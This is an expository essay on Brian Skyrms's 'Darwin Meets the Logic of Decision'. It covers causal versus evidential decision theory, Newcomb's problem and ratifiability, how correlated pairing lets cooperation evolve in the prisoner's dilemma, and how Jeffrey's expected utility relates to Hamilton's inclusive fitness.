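# Skyrms's "Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision": Correlated Evolution and Evidential Reasoning

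## How do causal and evidential reasoning disagree about the prisoner's dilemma?

In 1994 the philosopher Brian Skyrms argued that natural selection can establish cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, which orthodox game theory rules out as irrational. In this two-player game, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation can take over a population when cooperators and defectors each mostly meet their own kind. The sum that governs its spread is one that Richard Jeffrey had proposed in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) as a measure for making rational choices.

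Skyrms set out the argument in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), published in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. Two years later, Skyrms reprinted substantial portions of the paper in the third chapter of *Evolution of the Social Contract*, for a wider public. The chapter, *Mutual aid* (Skyrms 2014), opens with Thomas Henry Huxley's 1888 claim that outside the family the normal state of existence was a Hobbesian war of each against all. According to Skyrms, the anarchist prince Petr Kropotkin answered with a series of articles, later a book, from which the chapter takes its title. The second edition of 2014 adds sections on the mechanisms that bring like together with like and on inclusive fitness, a measure that credits an organism with its effects on others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. In the preface, Skyrms calls the book's aims "explanatory rather than normative"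 and disclaims any criticism of rational decision theory as a guide to choice.

Philosophers were arguing over Jeffrey's measure before Skyrms applied it to biology, and the prisoner's dilemma was one of the cases they argued about.

### Two ways to average the same payoffs

A theory of rational choice needs some way to score an act whose result depends on things the agent doesn't know. Call the possible conditions of the world states. The statistician Leonard Savage scored an act by averaging its payoffs over the states, each weighted by its plain, unconditional probability:

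U(A) = Σ pr(K) × u(A, K)

Here A is the act, K runs over the states, and u(A, K) is what the act pays in that state. Jeffrey weighted each state by its probability given the act:

V(A) = Σ pr(K | A) × u(A, K)

If the act carries no information about the state, the two formulas give the same number. Jeffrey wanted the second formula because acts often change the state, and conditional probabilities reflect that change without referring to causes. Evidential decision theory is the view that a rational agent maximizes V. Causal decision theory also averages payoffs, but over states that the act cannot influence, and it does not adjust their weights for evidence the act provides about them.

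In the prisoner's dilemma the state that matters to one player is what the other one does. The prisoners sit in separate cells, they can't communicate, and neither one's act has any effect on the other's. So the other player's act already is a state beyond the agent's influence, and Savage's formula can stand in for causal reasoning with no further adjustment. (Where acts do push the states about, a causal theorist has to redescribe the states first.)

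Skyrms's prisoners are called Max and Moritz. Max thinks Moritz will probably make the same choice as him. The table gives Max's payoff for each combination of acts and the probability he assigns to that combination before deciding.

| | Moritz cooperates | Moritz defects |
|---|---|---|
| Max cooperates | pays 0.9, probability 0.45 | pays 0, probability 0.05 |
| Max defects | pays 1, probability 0.05 | pays 0.6, probability 0.45 |

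For Savage's formula Max needs only the overall probability that Moritz cooperates, which is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Then:

- U(cooperate) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45
- U(defect) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

Max should defect. For Jeffrey's formula he needs the probability that Moritz cooperates given each of his own acts. If Max cooperates it is 0.45 out of 0.5, or 0.9. If he defects it is 0.05 out of 0.5, or 0.1. Then:

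- V(cooperate) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81
- V(defect) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64

Now Max should cooperate, with the same payoffs and the same beliefs.

Savage's formula favors defection whatever Max believes about Moritz. If m is the overall probability that Moritz cooperates, the expected payoff of defecting is higher by 0.6 − 0.5m, which is always at least 0.1. This is the arithmetic behind the appeal to dominance. Cooperation is a dominated act, meaning that some alternative pays more whatever the other player does, and a dominated act always loses when both rows of the table are given the same weights. Jeffrey's formula can favor a dominated act because it gives the two rows different weights. Here it does so only if the correlation is fairly strong. If Max thinks Moritz is equally likely to match him whichever act he chooses, cooperation has the higher expected payoff only when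 the probability of a match exceeds 10/13, or about 0.77.

### Newcomb's problem and the other prisoner

The best-known case of this conflict is Newcomb's problem, a single agent's decision that Robert Nozick brought to philosophers' attention in 1969. The agent faces a transparent box holding a thousand dollars and an opaque box holding either a million dollars or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

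Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calculates the payoffs for a predictor who is right nine times in ten. By Jeffrey's formula, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. By the causal calculation, taking both is always worth exactly $1,000 more, because the agent's choice doesn't affect whether the million is there.

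In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis argued that Newcomb's problem is more than a philosopher's invention, because every prisoner whose partner is enough like him faces it. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take or leave a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. As in Newcomb's problem, each prisoner can take a sure thousand, and nothing he does now can affect whether he gets the million. The one apparent difference is that the million depends on a prediction in Newcomb's problem and on the other prisoner's choice in the dilemma.

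Lewis removed that difference in steps. The prediction needn't come before the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. Nor does anyone have to make a prediction. It's enough that the million depends on the outcome of some process that could have warranted one. The obvious such process is simulation, in which a replica of the agent is put in a replica of the predicament to see what it does. Replicas can be good or bad, and the most readily available kind is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

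Causal and evidential reasoning can disagree even when the replica is a poor one. Suppose the agent estimates how likely the process is to match his choice if he takes the thousand and how likely if he leaves it, then averages the two figures. By Jeffrey's formula, he should leave the thousand if that average exceeds 0.5005, assuming that value is proportional to money. The threshold is so low because the million is much larger than the thousand. Max's threshold is 0.77 because he has much more to lose by cooperating and much less to gain. Below the threshold, both theories recommend defecting, so they may not disagree about a dilemma between strangers who have little in common.

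In Lewis's version, the defector gains the same thousand whatever the other prisoner does, whereas Max gains 0.1 by defecting on a cooperator and 0.6 by defecting on a defector. This difference shifts the threshold, but the two formulas still disagree. Other philosophers have found deeper differences between the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry reports Susan Hurley's objection that prisoners who know each other to be rational, and know how the other ranks the outcomes, may have the option of acting jointly, which nobody has with a predictor. Hurley may be right, but this would be a separate reason to cooperate and wouldn't show that the two formulas agree. José Luis Bermúdez has also challenged Lewis's identification of the two problems, and Céspedes (2013) defended Lewis against him in *There are replicas and replicas*.

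Lewis would defect and take the thousand no matter how alike the two prisoners are, even if they are certain to decide alike. He calls defecting "ratting", and says he chose the word because he considers the act rational.

### The charge of spurious correlation

Critics of Jeffrey's formula object that it gives an act credit for good news the act did nothing to cause. Cooperating scores 0.81 for Max because Moritz has a 0.9 probability of cooperating if Max does, and that probability comes from their being alike. Whatever made them alike happened before either entered his cell, and Max's act is a symptom of it. If Max cooperates, he may learn something pleasant about Moritz, but Moritz would have done the same thing anyway, and Max has given up whatever he could have gained by defecting.

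A medical example makes the complaint easier to feel. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the hypothesis that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that a gene inclines some people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Jeffrey later put illustrative numbers on this hypothesis in *Decision*. Suppose that carriers of the bad variant continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2, that everyone else continues with probability 0.5 and gets cancer with probability 0.01, and that a given smoker has a 0.3 chance of carrying the bad variant. The probability of cancer is then about 0.093 given that the smoker continues and 0.025 given that the smoker quits. A smoker who goes by these conditional probabilities and cares enough about avoiding cancer will quit. Yet on Fisher's hypothesis, quitting does not lower anyone's risk of cancer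 and is only a sign that the smoker had the better gene all along.

Some evidentialists are unpersuaded and hold that one should take the single box and cooperate with one's near-copy. Jeffrey thought at the time that the causal answers were right, and looked for a way to reach them within his own theory.

### Jeffrey's repair

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey proposed that a rational agent should perform only ratifiable acts, meaning acts that are still best by the probabilities the agent would have when about to perform them. Skyrms (1990) turned this into an exact test in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. The agent supposes that she is about to do A, adopts the probabilities for the states that go with that supposition, and uses them to compare all her options by Savage's formula. A is ratifiable if it comes out at least as good as every alternative.

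When Max is on the brink of cooperating, he thinks the probability that Moritz will cooperate is 0.9. At that probability, cooperating is worth 0.81, but switching to defection would be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, so cooperation fails the test. When Max is on the brink of defecting, he puts the probability that Moritz will cooperate at 0.1. Defecting is then worth 0.64 and switching to cooperation only 0.09, so defection passes. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because the test uses the same probabilities to evaluate both acts, and a dominated act then always has the lower expected value.

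The test rests on the idea that deliberation can remove a correlation. Early on, Max doesn't know what he will do, and his act would be evidence about what sort of person he is, and so about Moritz. By the end, he knows his own beliefs and desires and has nearly settled on an act. If his likeness to Moritz works through those beliefs and desires, performing the act gives him no more evidence about Moritz. Similarly, once Fisher's smoker knows which gene he has, his probability of cancer is 0.2 or 0.01 whether he quits or not, so smoking and cancer are no longer correlated. Without the correlation, Jeffrey's formula and Savage's agree, and both favor defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

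Skyrms doubted that deliberation really gets that far. He built a model in which the agent moves gradually towards whichever act currently has the higher Jeffrey score, while the correlation fades as he nears certainty about either act. In Huttegger's reconstruction for Newcomb's problem, an undecided agent still sees a strong correlation, so he becomes more inclined to take one box. As he grows surer of that choice, the correlation weakens until it no longer makes up for the thousand he would forgo, and he becomes less inclined to take one box. He can settle where the two acts score equally, almost sure of taking one box but never fully decided. From other starting points, he ends up certain of taking both. Huttegger's own model lets the correlation keep fading even while the two acts are tied, on the grounds that the agent still has something to learn about himself. In that model, an agent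 who starts undecided always ends up taking both boxes. This seems more faithful to Jeffrey's idea, since an agent who can still see a correlation has no good reason to stop deliberating.

Still, the argument that deliberation removes the correlation assumes that people do what they decide to do. Bas van Fraassen raised this problem with Jeffrey using a prisoner's dilemma between clones. If Max has decided to cooperate but thinks he may fail to carry out his decision, and expects Moritz to fail when he does, then Max's act is still evidence about Moritz after Max has chosen. *Impartiality and causal decision theory* notes that deliberation removes the correlation only if choices and acts are themselves correlated closely enough.

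The test for ratifiability relies on causal judgment, because it requires separating acts from the states they cannot influence. Skyrms observed that anyone who has made this separation can skip the test and simply calculate Savage's expected utility. *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006) makes the stronger claim that valid arguments from ratifiability presuppose causal decision theory.

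Jeffrey came to accept that ratifiability broke down in certain cases, and in *Decision* he argued instead that Newcomb problems are not really decision problems because they stipulate too much. Max's table shows the problem. Its four probabilities already fix the chance that Max will cooperate at 0.5, even though Max is supposed to be still deciding whether to cooperate. If a hidden trait drives both prisoners' choices, then as Max leans towards one act his conditional probabilities should change too, so he can't base his final choice on the 0.9 and 0.1 he began with. Fixed probabilities like these better suit an observer who watches many pairs of prisoners and records how often each combination of acts occurs.

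## How does correlated pairing let cooperation spread?

In an evolving population, such an observer would record the share of cooperators and the proportion of cooperators whose partners also cooperate. Both are facts about the population that no organism has to deliberate about, so the worry about fixing the probability of one's own choice doesn't arise. Skyrms argued in 1994 that this makes *The Logic of Decision* the correct framework for evolution with correlated encounters.

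### Payoffs as offspring

Suppose each organism inherits one strategy from a single parent and keeps it for life. Organisms meet in pairs, play the prisoner's dilemma once, and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. With Max and Moritz's payoffs, a cooperator that meets a defector leaves no offspring. Only the ratios between payoffs matter here, so multiplying every payoff by ten would make the population larger without changing the proportions of cooperators and defectors.

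Write p(A) for the share of the population that plays strategy A, U(A) for A's average payoff, or fitness, and Ū for the average fitness of the whole population. The share in the next generation is then

p′(A) = p(A) × U(A) / Ū

Under this rule, called the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share grows if its fitness is above the population average and shrinks if it is below. The rule doesn't require genes. In a later lecture, *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2007) allows that cultural evolution or social learning may drive the change instead.

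If organisms meet at random, each has the same chance of meeting a cooperator, equal to the cooperators' share of the population, p. Fitness then follows Savage's formula, with population shares in place of an agent's probabilities. In an evenly split population, cooperators get 0.45 and defectors 0.8, the same figures Max got. Cooperators fall from 50% of the population to 36% in the next generation, then to 20%, then to 6%. Defectors have the higher fitness at every share, so they take over from any mixed starting point. Everyone then gets 0.6, whereas everyone would get 0.9 if all cooperated.

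The game doesn't require players to meet at random. When they don't, a strategy's fitness is its average payoff weighted by how often it actually meets each strategy, as in Jeffrey's formula. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, summarizes the contrast by saying that random pairing gives Savage and correlation gives Jeffrey. If nine in ten cooperators and one in ten defectors have cooperating partners, cooperators have a fitness of 0.81 and defectors 0.64, the same as Max's Jeffrey scores, and an evenly split population moves to 56% cooperators.

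Those pairing proportions can't stay put, though. Every mixed pair contains one cooperator and one defector, so the number of cooperators with defecting partners must equal the number of defectors with cooperating partners:

p × pr(D | C) = (1 − p) × pr(C | D)

Proportions of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy this only when p is one half. Once selection changes the shares, at least one of the proportions must change too. A model of correlated evolution therefore needs a rule for how pairing depends on the makeup of the population.

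### Perfect correlation

Under the simplest pairing rule, every organism meets only its own kind. Jeffrey's sum then has a single term, so the fitness of A is u(A, A), the payoff to A when it meets another A. This fitness is the same regardless of each type's share of the population.

To see what follows, take two strategies, A and B, and divide the replicator equation for one by the equation for the other. The population average cancels:

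p′(A) / p′(B) = [p(A) / p(B)] × [u(A, A) / u(B, B)]

Each generation multiplies the ratio of A's share to B's by the same constant. If A does better against itself than B does against itself, that constant is greater than one, so the ratio grows without limit and A's share approaches 100%. With more than two strategies, the share of the one that does best against itself also approaches 100%, as long as that strategy is present at the start.

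Defection dominates cooperation because it earns more against any given partner. The proof doesn't use this fact, because under perfect correlation cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors meet only defectors. Cooperators therefore always earn 0.9 and defectors always earn 0.6, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors rises by half in every generation. If cooperators begin as 1% of the population, they are a majority after 12 generations and about 97% after 20.

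Kant's categorical imperative is to act only on principles that one could will to be universal laws. In *Mutual aid*, Skyrms offers a "Darwinian" version: act only so that fitness is greatest if others act likewise. Organisms don't have to understand this rule or try to obey it, because under perfect correlation, selection leaves the strategies that conform to it.

### How much correlation is enough?

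Most real correlation is weaker. In a standard model, an organism meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets one drawn at random from the whole population. *Positive and negative selective assortment* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, 2025) treats this as the reference model. If p is the share of cooperators, a cooperator meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)p. The difference between these probabilities is r for any value of p. This difference is the assortment coefficient, which the economist Ted Bergstrom calls an index of assortativity in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*.

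With Max and Moritz's payoffs:

- U(cooperate) = 0.9 × [r + (1 − r)p]
- U(defect) = 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − r)p

Cooperators do better than defectors when their share of the population, p, is greater than (1.2 − 1.8r) / (1 − r). If r is above 2/3, this condition holds even when cooperators are very rare, so cooperation always takes over. If r is below 1/4, the condition fails even when almost everyone cooperates, so cooperation always dies out. If r is between those values, cooperation takes over when the starting share of cooperators is above the threshold and dies out when it is below.

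| Assortment coefficient r | Share of cooperators needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% |
| 0.4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 30% |

The middle range exists because cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's payoff by 0.6 against a defector but only 0.1 against a cooperator. When cooperators are rare, those not paired with their own kind mostly meet defectors and take the larger loss. *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas* (Nax and Rigos, 2015) finds the same two thresholds in other prisoner's dilemmas where a cooperator loses more to a defector than a defector gains from a cooperator. If the two losses are equal, the thresholds merge into one, and cooperation spreads when r times the benefit to the partner exceeds the loss, which is Hamilton's rule.

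So moderate correlation can sustain cooperation without being enough to start it. At r = 0.5, a population of cooperators can resist invasion by defectors, but a few cooperators in a population of defectors will die out.

### Cooperators who look for each other

A constant r is convenient, but it doesn't explain why organisms tend to meet their own type. Skyrms also worked out a model in which the correlation comes from recognition. Organisms first meet at random. Two cooperators who meet recognize each other and stay together, while all the others return to a pool and pair up at random, with no further choice of partner.

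A cooperator finds another in the first round with probability p. The pool therefore contains p(1 − p) cooperators and all the 1 − p defectors, as fractions of the original population, and cooperators make up p/(1 + p) of it. Adding the two chances gives

pr(C | C) = p + (1 − p) × p/(1 + p) = 2p/(1 + p)

A defector always ends up in the pool, so its chance of meeting a cooperator is p/(1 + p). The difference between the two, r, is also p/(1 + p).

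Here the correlation depends on how common cooperators are. It is close to zero when they are rare, because they hardly ever find each other, and rises towards one half as they become common. Cooperators have a fitness of 1.8p/(1 + p) and defectors (p + 0.6)/(1 + p), so cooperation takes over if p starts above 0.75 and dies out if it starts below. This sort of recognition is therefore very good at protecting established cooperation but doesn't help the first cooperators.

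Whether cooperators can refuse to play with defectors also matters. In the model of Izquierdo and colleagues, each player inspects a sample of k possible partners and picks one of its own kind if it can, but a player who is picked cannot refuse. When almost everyone cooperates, the last few defectors find only cooperators in their samples and earn 1, while cooperators earn 0.9. Defection therefore never disappears completely, however large k is. With Max and Moritz's payoffs and a sample of two, the model's formulas give cooperators the advantage only when they make up between 56% and 83% of the population. A population that starts in that range settles at 83% cooperators.

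### What replaces the evolutionarily stable strategy

Biologists usually test whether a strategy can stay dominant in a population by asking if it is evolutionarily stable. John Maynard Smith and George Price popularized this idea in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if it does better against A than any rival does. If a rival does equally well against A, then A must do better against the rival than the rival does against itself.

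The test assumes random pairing, so in a population made up almost entirely of A, the rare mutants also meet A almost all the time. In Max and Moritz's game, defection is stable by this test and cooperation isn't. Under perfect correlation the reverse is true, since a small group of cooperators will take over a population of defectors, and a small group of defectors will die out among cooperators.

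Skyrms replaced the old stability test with a version of Jeffrey's ratifiability. A strategy is strictly ratifiable if, when it is on the brink of taking over, its fitness is higher than every rival's, given the pairing proportions that would hold then. It is adaptive ratifiable if its fitness is above the population average in every mixed state close enough to complete takeover. By the replicator rule, an adaptive ratifiable strategy grows whenever the population is near complete takeover, so small invasions die out. If pairing is random, the same pure strategies pass the adaptive test and the old one.

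In the recognition model, cooperation is strictly ratifiable. As p approaches one, cooperators earn 0.9, while a rare defector meets a cooperator only half the time and earns 0.8. Defection is also strictly ratifiable, because rare cooperators earn almost nothing. Ratifiability identifies the populations that can resist invasion, but which one evolves depends on whether the share of cooperators starts above or below the tipping point of 75%.

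Max's cooperation failed Jeffrey's ratifiability test because he had to evaluate both acts with the same probabilities. In the population, each strategy keeps its own pairing proportions even when almost everyone cooperates. The rare defectors still meet a different mix of partners than the cooperators do, so a dominated strategy like cooperation can be ratifiable.

### Where correlation falls short

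Organisms that stay near their birthplace often have neighbors like themselves, so location is an obvious source of correlation. But this correlation doesn't guarantee that cooperation takes over, because defectors persist at the edges in the one-dimensional spatial model Skyrms describes.

Suppose players like Max and Moritz stand in a line and each plays both neighbors. A cooperator inside a cluster averages 0.9, while one at the edge averages 0.45. The defector just across the border averages 0.8, and a defector between two other defectors averages 0.6. Suppose also that each player copies the highest scorer among itself and its two neighbors. The cooperator at the edge then copies the cooperator behind it and keeps cooperating. The defector across the border keeps defecting because it outscores both of its neighbors, so the border never moves.

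Defectors might switch if they could see the successful cooperators deeper inside the cluster. In the 2007 lecture, Skyrms reports that a small clump of cooperators can take over a population if players imitate over a sufficiently wider area than they interact in. That result is for the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators may not take over even under this condition. If the players on the line can copy from up to two places away, the defector at the border does switch. But if a block of defectors shrinks to one, that defector plays two cooperators, averages 1, and becomes the most successful player on the line. Its four nearest neighbors then copy it, and the block forms again.

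Correlation can also be negative, with unlike strategies meeting more often than they would by chance. In one of Skyrms's examples, selection under negative correlation settles at an average fitness of 20, although 25 is possible. This can happen because, under the replicator rule, the population stops changing when no strategy present has above-average fitness, even if another mix would be better for everyone.

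Negative correlation can even favor an act that hurts the organism performing it. In Skyrms's game Prisoner's Delight, an organism paired with a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, and one paired with a defector gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Cooperation is dominant, but if everyone meets the opposite type, cooperators get 1 and defectors get 2. This perfect negative correlation is possible only while the two types are equally common. A weaker negative correlation arises in any small population paired at random, because nobody can be their own partner. Among two cooperators and two defectors, for example, each meets the other type two times in three.

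### Does anything justify assuming positive correlation?

If correlation can help or harm cooperation, a modeler who assumes the helpful kind has assumed much of the result. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, made this objection to another of Skyrms's models, in which two players divide a cake. Each demands a third, a half or two thirds, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. With random pairing, some populations evolve to equal division, and others settle into a mix in which half the players demand two thirds and half demand a third. When Skyrms added a correlation of 0.2 for every strategy, this mix almost disappeared.

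D'Arms and colleagues asked why greedy players should meet each other more often than by chance, since they get nothing when they do. Their simulations let players correlate only where it benefited them. When only players who demanded half sought out their own kind, the greedy-modest outcome reappeared. When greedy players also avoided one another, the set of starting points leading to that outcome grew by about two thirds, and lowering players' payoffs for being choosy enlarged it by roughly another 13%. D'Arms and colleagues accepted that genetic clustering might justify positive correlation for every strategy, but objected that Skyrms had given no reason to think anyone inherits a bargaining strategy, and that he had wanted his explanation to cover cultural change and reasoned choice as well.

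The criticism is fair, and it applies to any model that sets r by hand. It doesn't undermine the conditional claim about the prisoner's dilemma, and D'Arms and colleagues grant in a footnote that cooperation can evolve in that game if the players are correlated. The two games also give players different incentives when it comes to partners. In the cake game, a modest player has no reason to avoid a greedy one, so unlike partners can be content with each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone would rather have a cooperator as a partner, and a cooperator paired with a defector wants to leave. If players can tell cooperators from defectors and refuse partners, self-interest pushes towards positive correlation. If they can't refuse, defectors have a strong incentive to seek out cooperators.

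Skyrms cites kinship, location, recognition and repeated play to justify assuming correlated pairing. Relatives are likely to have inherited the same strategy, so interaction within families correlates strategies without anyone choosing a partner. Location has a similar effect when offspring settle near their parents, with the limits already described.

Recognition is more fragile, since a defector that passes for a cooperator gets a cooperator's partners. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026) finds that selection can still favor cooperation when recognition is imperfect, provided organisms rarely mutate from one strategy to the other, because clusters of cooperators then last longer. Organisms must also pair with others that share their visible traits more often than they would by chance.

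Repeated play correlates acts, even if the players meet at random. Skyrms compares unconditional defectors with players of tit for tat, who cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. Tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other but cooperate with defectors only in the first round. Yet in Skyrms's example, where each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, tit for tat spreads only if more than two thirds of the population already plays it. An evenly split population ends in universal defection. Skyrms accepts that a mechanism that sometimes generates enough correlation may not always do so, and that each mechanism has to be examined separately.

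There is now a better reply to D'Arms and colleagues about the cake game than the one they were given. When players bargain with neighbors on a grid and imitate the most prosperous, clusters of equal sharing form and produce the correlation that the earlier model assumed. Nax and Rigos also let the degree of assortment evolve, through a kind of continuous vote in which players push for more or less of it according to their latest payoffs. In most of their cases, the population ends up with either complete assortment or none.

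## Do evolved organisms act as if they reasoned evidentially?

Biologists often predict which trait will evolve by imagining an organism that can choose its own traits and wants as many offspring as possible. The philosopher Elliott Sober called this the heuristic of personification. As Okasha and Martens (2016) formulate it in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, selection favors a trait if and only if a rational individual trying to maximize its fitness would choose that trait over the alternatives. The heuristic doesn't assume that organisms think. In a review of Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Robert Wilson gives the example of cactus spines, which a biologist may describe as the plant's strategy for surviving herbivores although a cactus has no psychology.

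In *Three Differences Between Evolution and Deliberation* (1998), Sober argued that the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample to the heuristic. A rational player defects, but cooperators can spread when pairing is correlated, so the heuristic can give the wrong prediction. It is sure to be right only when cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator.

Sober recognized that this argument assumes a rational agent never performs a dominated act, which some decision theorists deny because of Newcomb's problem. He therefore concluded only that the heuristic fails if the dominance principle is correct.

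The philosopher Johannes Martens replied in 2011 by supposing that the imagined organism uses Jeffrey's formula. An organism that weights its payoffs by the chance of meeting each type, given its own act, will cooperate exactly when cooperators are the fitter type. Martens added that this needn't mean giving up dominance, since Jeffrey's later test of ratifiability is consistent with it. But an agent who performs only ratifiable acts defects in the prisoner's dilemma, which would bring back Sober's counterexample, so the reply works only with Jeffrey's original formula.

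With that formula, a strategy's Jeffrey score is its fitness, so the heuristic can't fail and its success is less impressive than it looks. If some other kind of reasoner would make the same choices, evolved cooperation gives no special reason to compare organisms to evidential reasoners.

### Hamilton's correction

Biologists already had another candidate from Hamilton (1964), *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, which concluded that each organism should appear to be "attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". An organism's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it actually has, minus the effect of its neighbors' behavior on that number, plus the effects of its own behavior on its neighbors' offspring, each multiplied by a coefficient of relatedness. Early writers often took this coefficient from family trees, which give 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for grandchildren.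 Okasha and Martens define it statistically, which makes it equal to the assortment coefficient, r, for organisms that interact in pairs.

In the 2002 paper, Skyrms fitted Hamilton's idea into Jeffrey's framework. Inclusive fitness seems to keep the unconditional probabilities of random pairing and to correct the payoffs instead. For the result to come out right, the correction must equal the whole difference that correlated pairing makes:

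Hamilton's correction = Jeffrey fitness − Savage fitness

With two strategies, the correction for each is its payoff against its own kind minus its payoff against the other kind, multiplied by the increase in its probability of meeting its own kind over random pairing. In the evenly split population with Max and Moritz's payoffs, correlation raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The correction for cooperators is (0.9 − 0) × 0.4 = 0.36, which raises their fitness from 0.45 to 0.81. For defectors it is (0.6 − 1) × 0.4 = −0.16, which lowers their fitness from 0.8 to 0.64.

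Hamilton's rule follows if costs and benefits are additive, meaning that cooperating always costs the cooperator c and always gives the partner b, whatever the partner does. Under random pairing, cooperators then do worse than defectors by exactly c. Correlation raises the cooperators' fitness by b × [pr(C | C) − pr(C)] and lowers the defectors' by b × [pr(D | D) − pr(D)]. The two bracketed terms add up to pr(C | C) − pr(C | D), which is r. Correlation therefore shifts the comparison by rb, and cooperators are fitter when

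rb > c

Skyrms concluded that inclusive fitness and ordinary expected fitness are equal. Hamilton subtracts the extra help a cooperator gets from other cooperators and adds the extra help it gives them, and for the average cooperator these amounts are the same. Inclusive fitness therefore differs from expected fitness only in counting help given instead of help received.

### One behavior, two kinds of reasoner

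Counting the help an organism gives suggests a different imaginary organism. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and r is 1/2. The table shows a player's own payoff and, next to it, that payoff plus r times the partner's. This sum is the usual way to turn inclusive fitness into a payoff for a game.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
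| Cooperate | own 2, inclusive 3 | own −1, inclusive 0.5 |
| Defect | own 3, inclusive 2.5 | own 0, inclusive 0 |

Defecting is better by 1 in both columns if we count only the agent's own payoffs, but cooperating is better by 0.5 in both columns if we count inclusive payoffs. An agent who cares half as much about its partner as about itself can therefore use Savage's formula, respect dominance and still cooperate. A selfish agent who uses Jeffrey's formula also favors cooperating by 0.5, which is the value of rb − c.

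Martens defended this causal description in 2017. He argued that Savage's model of choice predicts evolution correctly, provided that payoffs are inclusive and additive and that no organism manipulates or coerces another.

In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens (2019) went further and argued that inclusive fitness also gives the better account of causes. The rival direct fitness method counts an organism's own offspring and attributes them to its own type and its partner's. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but Martens holds that only inclusive fitness separates the causes unambiguously. The prisoner's dilemma shows why this is plausible. A cooperator's act lowers its own fitness and raises its partner's, but it doesn't cause the partner to cooperate, just as Max's act doesn't influence Moritz. Inclusive fitness counts only the effects of an organism's own act, whereas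 direct fitness includes help the organism receives because partners are alike.

This is a good argument about how to explain the spread of cooperation, but it doesn't show that evolved organisms have altruistic goals. Their behavior fits a selfish evidential reasoner and a causal reasoner with a concern for others equally well. With people, one could look for separate evidence of what they value and expect, but a bacterium doesn't value or expect anything, so there is nothing further to find out. Martens himself questioned, in *Inclusive Fitness as a Measure of Biological Utility*, whether inclusive fitness is the right reading of what organisms seem to pursue. Even in the additive game, many other payoffs would lead to the same choices because, as Okasha and Martens point out, adding the same amount to both entries in a column never changes which act is best.

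### When costs and benefits don't add up

Skyrms had already found a case where the inclusive payoff gives the wrong prediction. In 1971 Hamilton had recommended adding r times the partner's payoff to one's own as a simple test for games between relatives. Skyrms applied this to a prisoner's dilemma between clones. Two defectors get 2 each, two cooperators get 3 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 1. For clones r is 1, so each player's inclusive payoff is the pair's total: 4 if both defect, 6 if both cooperate and 8 if they differ. By Hamilton's test, each player does best by doing the opposite of its partner, and the population should settle at two thirds cooperators. But clones only meet their own type, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation takes over.

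Skyrms criticized Hamilton's test because it counts some benefits twice by multiplying r by whole payoffs instead of differences between payoffs. Okasha and Martens showed that this double counting is a problem only when payoffs aren't additive.

Okasha and Martens tested the heuristic on an infinite population of asexual organisms that interact in pairs with a constant r. They worked out which strategy selection favors, then looked for the Nash equilibria of the same game between rational players, which are pairs of strategies that are best replies to each other. If the equilibria for a given payoff match the outcomes of selection, organisms behave as if they were maximizing that payoff. With the inclusive payoff, they match in the additive game, but not when two cooperators who meet each get an extra amount d, positive or negative.

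Max and Moritz's game has such a bonus. Each gets 0.6 if both defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the partner's by 0.4, so without the bonus two cooperators would get 0.4 each. They get 0.9, so d is 0.5.

Against a cooperator, the inclusive payoff is 0.9 × (1 + r) for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once r reaches 1/9. Selection, however, sustains it only when r is above 1/4. At r = 0.2, for example, two players who care about each other to that degree can settle on cooperating, because it is worth 1.08 to each and defecting would be worth 1. But in a population of cooperators with the same r, a rare defector averages 0.92 and a cooperator 0.9, so defectors spread.

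The inclusive payoff also gives the wrong result for defection. Against a defector, cooperating has an inclusive payoff of r and defecting has one of 0.6 × (1 + r), so mutual defection is an equilibrium at every r. In the population, however, a few cooperators can invade once r is above 2/3.

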